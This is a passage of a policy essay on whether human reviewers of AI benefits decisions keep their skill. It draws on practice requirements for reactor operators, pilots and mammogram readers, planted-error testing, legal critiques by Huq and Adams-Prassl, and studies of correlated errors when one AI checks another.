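Other rights can have the same weakness. A defendant whose lawyer has ten minutes to read the file has legal representation in name only, and outsiders may not notice how bad it is. Shalizi's book review *Pay Your Dues!* describes the upkeep that all rights need as "preventative maintenance". Reviewers used to maintain their skill through ordinary work, and the right itself does not replace that practice.

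Holmes and Sunstein stress that money spent on one right is not available for another, so their argument doesn't require an agency to keep a large reserve of reviewers whatever it costs. The salaries of 40 reserve reviewers could instead pay for staff who help people apply correctly, which might prevent more wrong refusals than the reviewers would correct.

Barnett worries that if rights are always a matter of weighing costs, they become hard to distinguish from other legal entitlements, and courts have fewer grounds for stepping in when someone claims a violation. An agency that cut its reserve from 40 reviewers to 20 could say that it had weighed the costs. Unless the law set a minimum, a judge would have little basis for deciding that 20 was too few.

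## What would keep reviewers competent, and how would anyone know?

A law could require reviewers to do a minimum amount of practice, as regulators already do for people who run nuclear reactors, fly airliners and read mammograms. These existing requirements offer a way to test the claim that nothing replaces the practice people lose to AI.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* requires American reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse emergencies such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary. The shifts keep them familiar with normal operation, and the rehearsals cover events they may never see at work.

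Airline pilots need much less recent practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and pilots may do them in an approved simulator. A pilot who lapses must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't explicitly require pilots to land by hand, and the aviation audit found that the FAA couldn't tell how often they flew manually.

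The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires doctors who interpret mammograms in the United States to have read at least 960 in the past 24 months. Those who fall short must read up to 240 under direct supervision before working independently again. According to the Federal Register (1996), no continuing test of competence in reading mammograms existed when the Food and Drug Administration proposed its experience requirements. The required number of readings seems to have been a substitute for such a test.

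England's minimum is 5,000 a year, more than ten times the American figure, so the two can hardly both mark the point where skill starts to fade. The government's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* tells screening services to audit the English minimum regularly.

The American rules for pilots and mammogram readers also count work done with a machine's help. A doctor could qualify by reading all 960 required mammograms with AI. A minimum practice requirement for benefits reviewers would have to count only claims they decided without seeing the system's answer.

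### Do practice floors preserve skill?

Some minimum practice requirements reflect research on how skills fade. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, regulators used the 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months to guide their rules on recent experience. American pilots who haven't flown for almost two years can still fly under visual flight rules if they carry no passengers. They lose the right to fly under instrument rules, which is more mentally demanding, after six months, although the pilots in the study had already got worse after four.

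The largest body of evidence on practice volume comes from breast screening. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) compared 759 readers in England who examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women over three years. It estimated how their results varied with the number of cases they read:

| Cases read per year | Women recalled for more tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
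|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

In cancer screening, busier readers raised fewer false alarms but found no more cancers. If the same were true of benefits reviewers, those with little practice would catch as many wrong refusals as busy ones, but would also overturn more correct refusals. Requiring a minimum amount of practice would then mostly save the agency money and do little for claimants.

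The comparison can't show what happens when people nearly stop practising, because it left out anyone who read fewer than 1,000 cases in three years. It also can't show that practice made the readers better. Screening services may give more work to readers who were already good, and reading many images in one sitting may itself reduce false alarms. The study had no data on each reader's years of experience. According to the study, England's 5,000 minimum originally came from expert opinion.

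*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* found a similar pattern in a smaller test, in which 28 radiologists all read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who didn't routinely read mammograms caught 84% of the cancers, and the other 21 caught 85%. But the seven correctly cleared only 56% of the healthy women, compared with 66% for the routine readers.

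Other research is inconsistent. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no relationship between how many cases people read and the share of cancers they caught, and five that found a positive one. Long experience may partly make up for low volume. In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, American radiologists who read fewer than 5,000 cases a year did about as well as busier colleagues, and the group had more than 15 years' experience. But only 16 Americans took part, which is too few to rule out a real difference.

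All of these studies compare people who happened to do different amounts of work. A better test would require a minimum amount of practice at some offices but not at others, then measure how well reviewers at both perform unaided. Until someone runs that test, the existing minimums show that regulators can require practice and enforce it, but not how much skill the requirement preserves.

### Reserving ordinary claims for people

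The most direct way to keep officials in practice is to let them keep deciding some claims. The invented agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and each official can decide 500. If it sets aside a random 5% for officials, ten of them have full-time casework. They see the same mix of claims as before, including sound claims and mistakes that nobody would have contested. The agency can also run its system on those 5,000 claims without acting on the results, and investigate every case where the system and the official disagree. That would help it find faults that affect people who never ask for a review.

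Apart from salaries, the main burden may fall on the claimants whose cases the agency reserves for officials. Suppose officials get 6% of claims wrong and the system gets 4% wrong. Officials would then make 300 wrong decisions on 5,000 reserved claims, where the system would have made 200. The extra 100 people would get wrong decisions, without being asked to agree, so that officials stay in practice for whoever requests a review later.

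The agency could avoid most of that harm by having the official decide first and comparing the decision with the system's before sending a letter. A second official would settle any disagreement. If people and the system never made the same mistake, they would disagree on about 500 of the 5,000 claims, enough work to occupy one more official for a year. The first official would still get the practice, along with prompt feedback. Some mistakes would remain, because people and the system would sometimes make the same one, and the second official would sometimes choose the wrong answer. To protect claimants from some of these mistakes, the agency could pay whenever either the first official or the system would have granted the claim, which would shift more of the risk from claimants to taxpayers.

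If officials turned out to be more accurate than the system, the people in the other 95,000 cases would lose out. There is similar uncertainty in medicine. Replying to letters about their Polish colonoscopy study, Budzyń and colleagues accept that withholding AI might disadvantage patients. They point out that randomised trials have found that AI improves detection, while many observational studies have found no benefit.

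Nobody appears to have tested a reserved share in a benefits agency. The closest proposal is scheduled work without AI for staff who normally use it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule such work, with real patients or in simulations, and track performance with and without AI separately. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest AI-free sessions for trainees.

Unaided detection fell at the Polish clinics, even though doctors there still worked without AI on some days, but it did not fall at the Japanese hospital. So time without AI may not be enough by itself to maintain skill. It could matter whether people know they are meant to be practising and whether anyone tells them what they missed.

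Staff may also avoid manual work if it can get them into trouble. Pilots avoid voluntary manual flying because it could trigger alerts in the systems that monitor flight data, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). A benefits official whose bonus depends on speed would have a similar reason to put off deciding claims by hand.

### Deciding before the machine does

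Where people still see every case, an agency can require them to record their own view before it shows them the system's. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for people who supervise AI agents, and note that it also leaves a record for later analysis. In experiments where volunteers judged defendants in invented criminal cases, wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled them more when they saw it before making their own judgement. This suggests that recording a view first reduces deference at the time, but it doesn't show that the habit preserves skill over several years.

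Short learning experiments give some reason to expect that it might. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and then without it. When requests for help cost less, people made more of them, and those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Later skill was more closely associated with how much people had reasoned for themselves than with how often they had asked for help.

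A gentler method is to give people feedback on how they use the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received such feedback later scored close to those who had never had AI. The feedback may therefore have protected their learning, but it didn't improve on practice without AI.

Recording a judgement first adds time to every case, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI. The practice also does little for an agency that has automated all its first decisions, because a reviewer there can form a view before reading the system's reasons but already knows that the system refused the claim.

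### Practising on invented or closed cases

Simulated cases put no claimant at risk, and they can show officials in a week as many unusual errors as they would otherwise see in years. Reactor operators rehearse a loss of coolant for the same reason. A benefits agency could use closed files with the names removed as practice cases, and tell officials immediately whether they had decided correctly.

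Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that each profession would have to check whether its exercises cover the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. This may be hard for benefits claims. An agency's trainers can easily invent a file with a loan from a sister, but they may not think of the odd combinations of circumstances that occur in real families. If they use past disputes instead, the exercises will include few ordinary, correctly decided claims.

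Evidence from aviation suggests that simulations are more effective alongside real work than in place of it. Regular simulator sessions didn't keep all the long-haul captains in the German studies up to licence standard. Most pilots in the survey that Halldale describes also thought simulator training alone was insufficient, though the survey didn't measure their skill.

### Rotation or a few specialists?

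The agency also has to decide who gets the practice. It could give the 5,000 reserved claims to ten full-time officials, or rotate 40 officials through the work for three months each. With rotation, each official would decide about 125 claims a year, and the agency would have the 40 people it needed to clear its backlog of faulty decisions within a year.

*Flying the Needles* similarly suggests that pilots could move more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. Its finding that recent practice predicts accuracy supports the idea, but the researchers didn't test rotation itself. An official who comes back after nine months in another job will be somewhat out of practice, so the agency might need to check their first few decisions. It would also have to find cover for the other job during the three months the official spends reviewing.

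A small team of specialists is cheaper, and the agency can afford to train two full-time reviewers well. But if one resigns, the agency loses half its reviewing experience. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting a system's errors and taking over when it fails as different ways for human oversight to be effective. The two specialists could be excellent at detecting errors in disputed claims and still be far too few to take over.

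Concentrating the work can also overload people. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* describes a Norwegian study in which readers did best when they read 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year. Above that, they tended to catch a smaller share of cancers, perhaps because of fatigue and time pressure.

Several agencies could share a larger corps, since files are easy to send. English breast-screening services already read images for one another. Under *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a service should offer this help only if all its own readers will still meet the yearly minimum. According to the guidance on reading from home, junior staff may learn less when experienced colleagues work elsewhere. A national corps could therefore keep its own members skilled while local offices stopped training their replacements.

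An agency can combine these options. Reserving a share of cases for officials gives them practice with ordinary cases, simulations add practice with rare errors, and rotation spreads both kinds of practice among more people. The agency can find out whether a combination works only by testing its staff.

### Testing people with planted errors

Ordinary records contain too few mistakes to show whether one reviewer is competent. Even in breast screening, a doctor must read about 2,770 mammograms a year before anyone can be 95% confident that the doctor's performance was adequate, according to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*. In the American practice it examined, one year of data was enough to confirm that every doctor had an acceptable recall rate, but not that every doctor found enough cancers. A benefits reviewer who sees a few wrong refusals a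 year would be much harder to assess. Usually, no one knows which refusals were wrong either, because the reviewer is supposed to find that out.

An agency can avoid both problems by planting errors. It takes files it has already verified, alters some so that the refusal is wrong, and gives the whole set to officials without saying which files it altered. It then measures the hit rate, which is the share of wrong refusals that an official reverses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound refusals that the official reverses.

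Both are necessary, because an official who reverses everything has a perfect hit rate. Researchers who study detection combine the two in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, and 5% lies below −1.645, so z(5%) is −1.645. An official who catches 50% of wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

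A more generous official who catches 79% of wrong refusals but also reverses 20% of sound ones would have a d′ of about 1.645 too. The two are equally good at telling wrong refusals from sound ones, but the second is more willing to reverse. An official who reverses refusals at random has a d′ of 0, regardless of how many they reverse.

Among the 28 radiologists, those who seldom read mammograms caught a similar share of cancers to the routine readers. But when false alarms are included, their combined results give a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the routine readers.

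#### How precise is the test?

With 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, Gan and Gan calculate that the official's d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the official might be catching anywhere from about a third to two thirds of wrong refusals. If the agency uses 400 sound files, the standard error drops to 0.16. The extra sound files help because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, and the smaller test produces only about five of them.

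The smaller test can show that this official falls well short of a standard of 90% hits at 5% false alarms, which requires a d′ of 2.93, but it can't track a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's economic model, one period without practice or training would lower the official's d′ only from 1.645 to about 1.53, a drop of less than half the standard error.

Each official would need nearly five months to work through 200 test files at the invented agency's usual pace. They would get practice, but few agencies would pay for that much time. A cheaper method is to give 40 officials five planted errors each and combine the results. The agency would learn how well its reviewers detect errors as a group, but not which officials need help.

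The share of wrong refusals in the test also matters. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far more cancers in their ordinary work than in a session where half the images showed cancer. A test in which half the refusals are wrong may therefore overstate how well officials catch errors in their ordinary work. To match a workload in which 5% of refusals are wrong, the agency would have to mix its 100 planted errors with 1,900 correct refusals.

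Test results also need checking against real work. British breast-screening readers take part in PERFORMS or an equivalent scheme. PERFORMS uses deliberately difficult cases, so a reader who scores low on it doesn't necessarily miss the same share of cancers in the clinic. The English *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* calls for comparing external test results with real-life results every year. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* provides some evidence that test scores are related to progress in clinical work. Among its 41 readers, those who caught more cancers in test images tended to improve more in their real cancer detection (correlation 0.69).

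#### Lost skill or deference?

To find out why officials miss errors, the agency can test them with and without the machine. Suppose its system gives each refusal a score for how likely it is to be wrong, and that the score alone would catch 80% of wrong refusals at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under Gan and Gan's assumptions, a capable official who also uses the score well would catch 91%. Two things could later go wrong:

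| Official, at 5% false alarms | Wrong refusals caught without the score | Wrong refusals caught with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, and uses the score well | 50% | 91% |
| Has lost skill | 20% | 84% |
| Still skilled, but just follows the score | 50% | 80% |

The official who has lost skill and the one who defers look almost alike when they can see the score, and both look fairly good. When the score is hidden, the official who has lost skill catches 20% of the errors, while the one who defers catches 50%.

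The 91% figure applies only if the official and the system rely on different clues. If they rely on the same ones, their combined result will be lower even when the official isn't deferring to the system. It may also be lower if the system shows only "refuse" or "grant", because that gives the official less information than a score. A result below 91% is therefore a reason to check for deference, but it doesn't prove it.

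Reviewers of disputes need a slightly different comparison. The system refused every claim they see, so its answer can't help them tell wrong refusals from sound ones, but it can make them reluctant to reverse any. Suppose an official catches 50% of wrong refusals with 5% false alarms when the system's answer and reasons are hidden. When both are visible, the official catches 20% and mistakenly reverses only 0.6% of sound refusals. d′, which measures how well the official tells the two kinds of refusal apart, is 1.645 both times, so the official can judge the claims as well as before but is more reluctant to reverse refusals. If the official caught only 20% with 5% false alarms when both were hidden, d′ would be 0.80, and the problem would be a lack of skill.

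The agency can also score the system on the same files. If the system's d′ drops on new claims, it has probably started to fail, even if it still appears to work normally. The agency would then know to call on its reserve reviewers before thousands of faulty decisions pile up.

#### Using the results

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. An official who spots every disguised loan may still miss a misjudged disability. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know their scores affect their careers may learn to recognise the planted files and take less care over the rest. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors should be given a break, rotated or retrained.

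Gan and Gan would use the results to set the practice floor itself. They propose borrowing all three parts of the reactor operators' rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The agency would choose what share of wrong refusals its reviewers must be able to catch, then use repeated tests and work records to estimate how much practice that takes, rather than copy a number of hours from another profession. If officials who decide 100 claims a year by hand meet the standard as reliably as those who decide 300, the agency can set the floor at 100. It doesn't need to reserve any real claims for practice if officials who train only on simulated cases also meet the standard year after year.

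## Is a skilled human reviewer still needed if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose the invented agency's system gets 4% of claims wrong and its officials get 6% wrong. It may seem odd to keep those officials in practice so they can correct a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

But a reviewer looks only at the few refusals that people dispute, often with evidence the system never had. People also want reviews for reasons other than accuracy. They may want a person to listen and answer, or someone they can hold responsible. The public may want people to keep control of the standards for who gets help. Some of these purposes depend on the reviewer's skill much more than others.

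### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, discusses a case that seems to prove the value of human review. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq thinks such stories are misleading. He would judge a system by all the mistakes that remain after review, including new ones that reviewers make. People whom the machine rightly refused will also ask for reviews, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from people refused by mistake, like Catherine Taylor. Who asks may depend on wealth and education. Huq also cites research in which probation officers reduced accuracy by overriding a risk-assessment tool. And reviewing single cases leaves an agency less time to repair the system for everyone.

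Huq therefore suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards. People would still audit the system, but nobody could demand a human review of their own case. He calls the idea tentative and leaves most of the details for later.

The research on probation officers concerns predictions, whereas Taylor's problem was a factual mistake that a person could check. Still, Huq's warning about new mistakes applies to both kinds of decision, as the agency's 400 disputed refusals show. Of these, 20 are wrong and 380 are sound:

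| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful: catches 80%, overturns about 1% of sound refusals | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Middling: catches 50%, overturns 5% of sound refusals | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Reverses every twentieth file unread | 1 | 19 | 38 |

The middling official has real skill but still leaves more wrong decisions than there would be without review. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the ratio of the reviewer's hit rate to false-alarm rate is higher than the ratio of sound refusals to wrong ones. Here that threshold is 380 ÷ 20 = 19. The careful reviewer's ratio is 76, and the middling official's is 10.

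A better machine raises the threshold. If only 5 of the 400 disputed refusals were wrong, the threshold would be 395 ÷ 5 = 79, and the careful reviewer would correct 4 mistakes and add about 4 new ones. As the machine improves, reviewers need more skill to correct more mistakes than they add, unless groundless disputes fall along with the errors. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a better machine also has less reason to pay for that skill.

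This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equal. If a wrong refusal leaves someone unable to pay the rent, an agency might count it as twice as bad as a wrong payment, and then even the middling official does slightly more good than harm. That official could also reverse only the clearest cases. At the stricter setting used earlier, which catches 20% of wrong refusals and overturns 0.6% of sound ones, the official would correct 4 mistakes and add about 2. If claimants can send in a loan agreement, almost any reviewer's ratio will be high.

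Huq's argument is strongest against reviewers who have only the file the machine has already processed. Whether their review helps or harms depends on how skilled they are.

### Has the right failed on its own aims?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, is harsher about the European right. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he considers the reasons people have given for Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts".

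Adams-Prassl had set out part of the reasoning a year earlier in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025). He argues that legislators misunderstood the technical research on keeping a "human in the loop", which doesn't support a general ban on automated decisions and suggests that human intervention can sometimes make things worse. He also thinks one rule can't sensibly cover lending, healthcare, public services and employment. Courts and data protection authorities have disagreed even about when a decision counts as solely automated.

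He would replace it with bans on automating particular decisions and with human involvement at other points. People "before the loop" would help shape a system before its launch, for example when an agency consults claimants. People "after the loop" would hear challenges to individual decisions, and people "above the loop" would regularly review the system's overall effects. The EU's Platform Work Directive already contains a targeted ban for work arranged through digital platforms. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account.

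Adams-Prassl's plan is less hostile to human review than "failed on all counts" suggests. Hearing challenges after the loop is very close to what a right to human review provides, and a 2023 blueprint he wrote with colleagues for regulating workplace algorithms includes a right to meaningful review. He objects to a general rule that relies on a person's presence to make automated decisions safe. An agency that followed his plan would still need people who could recognise a wrong refusal, both to hear challenges and to review the system as a whole. Claimants consulted before the launch wouldn't need that skill, though they might know things about family loans that the officials don't.

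His targeted bans would also help keep people in practice, because a manager who has to decide every dismissal personally still decides the easy ones.

### A model that followed the law more closely than judges did

Both critics could point to experiments in which a language model decided the same cases as human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a study in which 31 US federal judges had each decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The original researchers had varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which shouldn't have affected the legal question, and whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

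Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each of the four versions of the case 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges tended to be influenced by the defendant's character rather than the ruling. When the ruling supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while about 40% of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did.

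A second experiment tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law should govern a car accident. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 made no errors and reached the legally correct result significantly more often than 61 federal judges had. The experiment's design determined which answer counted as correct.

Posner and Saran nevertheless doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge. The war crimes study also included law students, and the model's decisions resembled the students' much more than the judges'. Posner and Saran argue that the model must therefore be worse than the judges, unless students are better at judging than professionals. They also suggest that experienced judges depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result, and that this keeps the law tolerable. They accept that no objective standard can show whose decisions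 were better.

The comparison with students is weaker than the paper suggests, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm and still be worse at most of the job. But none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so if they were correcting a harsh rule, nobody reading the decision could see or challenge that. In the judges' defense, the earlier ruling was persuasive rather than binding, so they were free to depart from it, and remorse might arguably have some bearing on what a defendant intended.

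When the law gives a clear answer, these experiments make it hard to defend human review by arguing that people apply rules better. Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes of that kind, subject to review by human judges. Neither experiment tested whether those judges would notice when a rule had started to produce unfair results, which is hard for people who see only appeals.

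### Could a second AI do the reviewing?

If human reviewers are the weak point, the agency could have a second AI system review the first one's refusals. The second system could read every page of every file at little cost, and fear of displeasing the ministry wouldn't affect its decisions. It could also check refusals that nobody disputes, which would help the many claimants who never ask for a review.

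How much it would catch depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 applicants qualify for a benefit, and each system working alone would wrongly refuse 5% of them. The first system refuses 50. For two systems with equal error rates, a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, simplifies to

share of the first system's errors that the second repeats = p + ρ(1 − p)

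where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong refusals repeated | Wrong refusals caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 36 |
| 0.56 | 29 | 21 |

The middle figure is roughly the average that Gorbett and colleagues found when pairs of openly available models judged whether simple claims were true. The highest comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

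Buying the second system from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

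None of these studies involved benefit claims. A second system that also received the claimant's letter and loan agreement would probably repeat fewer of the first system's mistakes. Even the result in the bottom row of the table is good for claimants who would otherwise get no review, provided the second system doesn't flag too many sound refusals. An agency could sensibly use a second system as a first check on every decision.

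Machines could also find some of their shared mistakes without human help. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that a payment was wages and also accept that it wasn't, both have certainly made a mistake. But if both call a loan wages and reject the opposite claim, the test misses the mistake because their answers are consistent. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against a small set of trusted examples, and someone has to make sure the answers to those examples are right.

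#### When the two systems disagree

If the dispute is about where some money came from, the agency can ask the bank or the claimant's sister, which would help more than asking an expert. A third AI could break the tie, but it might make the same error as one of the other two.

Some disagreements can't be settled by facts. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked AI models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other side can get full compensation. Lawyers have long disagreed about this. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. An agency that chose between such systems would also be choosing a view of what people owe each other, perhaps without knowing it.

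Judges and officials also disagree about values, but a hundred officials bring a range of views, and a claimant can appeal one official's decision to another. A single system applies the same view to everybody. Many disability decisions depend partly on values, since two people can agree on how much pain a man is in and still disagree about whether he should have to work.

Huq himself would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. In 2020 his reason was that the technology was too limited to make them. Language models can now write a reasoned answer to almost any ethical question, so the objection has to rest on who is entitled to decide. A legislature can settle some of these questions with general rules, without handling individual claims. Someone must still apply those rules to cases the legislature didn't foresee, and tell it when they work badly. That takes experience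 of real cases, which is also why Crootof expects the law to stop developing if judges lose touch with them.

### Who could tell that the machine had got worse?

A system's accuracy is an average over the claims it was tested on. Suppose a popular bank changes how it labels transfers, and the system begins to read loans between relatives as wages. The system would make that mistake on every affected claim, whereas a tired official might make it a few times a week. The agency could not detect the problem from the system's old 4% error rate, which was measured before the change.

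People aren't good at catching rare errors either. Breast radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. Software may detect a sudden change in the incoming data long before an official does, but the change alone doesn't show which decisions are wrong. The screeners in Allegheny County who overrode many of a faulty tool's scores could judge the individual reports for themselves.

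Claims reserved for officials could double as an audit of the system. Suppose two officials decide 1,000 of them a year without seeing its answers. If the officials never made mistakes, a rise in the system's error rate from 4% to 6% would push the number of disagreements from 40 to 60. If the officials get 6% wrong themselves and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the result is harder to read:

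| System's error rate | Officials' error rate | Disagreements in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 95 |
| 6% | 6% | 113 |
| 4% | 8% | 114 |

The agency would see almost the same increase whether the system or the officials had got worse. Investigating each disagreement would help if someone could work out whether the system or the official was right. The planted-error tests would show which explanation was correct.

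Auditing in this way takes far fewer people than reviewing every dispute. It may need hardly any expert judgement where the facts eventually become known, as they often do with income, but it needs the most where nobody ever learns the right answer.

### Would a sympathetic listener be enough?

Huq doubts that dignity favours human decisions at all, although many people would say that human review is about dignity and has little to do with error rates. An official who rushes through a claimant's private troubles, or takes a dislike to her, can humiliate her in a way that a machine doesn't. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have said they find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". Welfare claimants, who face a good deal of stigma, might feel the same.

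The best reply is that the agency should hire kinder people. They could be patient listeners with no particular knowledge of benefit rules, who spend half an hour with each claimant while the machine handles the legal side. Huq mentions research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that links the chance to be heard with a greater willingness to obey the law, although later researchers have challenged it. If being heard is valuable in itself, a warm novice may be a better listener than a brusque expert.

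But the woman whose claim the system refused also wants an answer. She says that the money was a loan from her sister and asks why it counted against her. A listener who doesn't know the rules can sympathise or read out the system's reasons, but can't answer her follow-up questions. Her comfort may also depend on believing that the listener could do something about the refusal. The agency could test this by telling claimants beforehand that the listener can't judge their claim, and seeing how many still want the meeting. Some probably would, but the agency would have been relying on a false belief to comfort the rest.

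The listener could pass her account to the system, which would then reconsider the claim. That might work well if she mentions the loan. But if she doesn't realise the payment matters, somebody has to know to ask about it. Officials learn which questions to ask by handling claims, though a good AI interviewer might learn them too.

A person can listen to a claimant without any skill in deciding claims. To answer the claimant, that person has to understand the rules well enough to explain them and to take the claimant's reasons seriously. This still requires less skill than a reviewer needs to find an error that nobody has pointed out.

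#### Someone to hold responsible

Accountability doesn't always require a skilled reviewer either. The head of an agency can answer for its system without being able to decide a claim, much as a hospital director answers for operations they couldn't perform. But the head does need reliable evidence about how well the system works.

The problem begins when the agency makes the reviewer responsible for the decision. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which workers take the blame when a system fails. An official who signs off refusals without being able to judge them is in that position. The signature tells the public who is responsible, but it doesn't make wrong refusals less likely. Fink, who wrote a commentary on the AI Act's oversight rules, warns in a podcast described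 by Leiden University (2026) against using a human in the loop as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

### Which versions of the argument survive

A right to human review can be valuable even when the reviewer has little skill. A novice can correct a mistake that a loan agreement proves, and can give a claimant a hearing that she values even if she loses. For a benefit that depends on income alone, an agency might need very few skilled reviewers if it had an accurate system, a second AI checking its refusals and a quick way to confirm facts. Huq's alternative could serve most of that agency's claimants better than a large staff of mediocre reviewers.

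A narrower version of the argument is much stronger. When a decision depends on a judgement that no document can settle, an unskilled reviewer will either confirm the machine's decision or add new mistakes, and a more accurate machine increases the danger of new mistakes. A disability claimant who gets such a reviewer has little protection against a wrong refusal. If she kept a legal right to review, it would have to be a right to competent review, or lawmakers would have to admit that the meeting was only a chance to be heard.

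Skilled people would still be needed even if Huq is right and nobody keeps an individual right to review. They would have to supply the trusted answers for audits, notice when the system has drifted and decide what to do about cases the rules didn't foresee. Two officials deciding 1,000 claims a year could do much of the auditing, and that work would keep them in practice on ordinary cases. But they couldn't redo 20,000 decisions if the audit found a serious fault, so an agency that relied on them would need a way to borrow more people or a rule for paying claimants while they waited.
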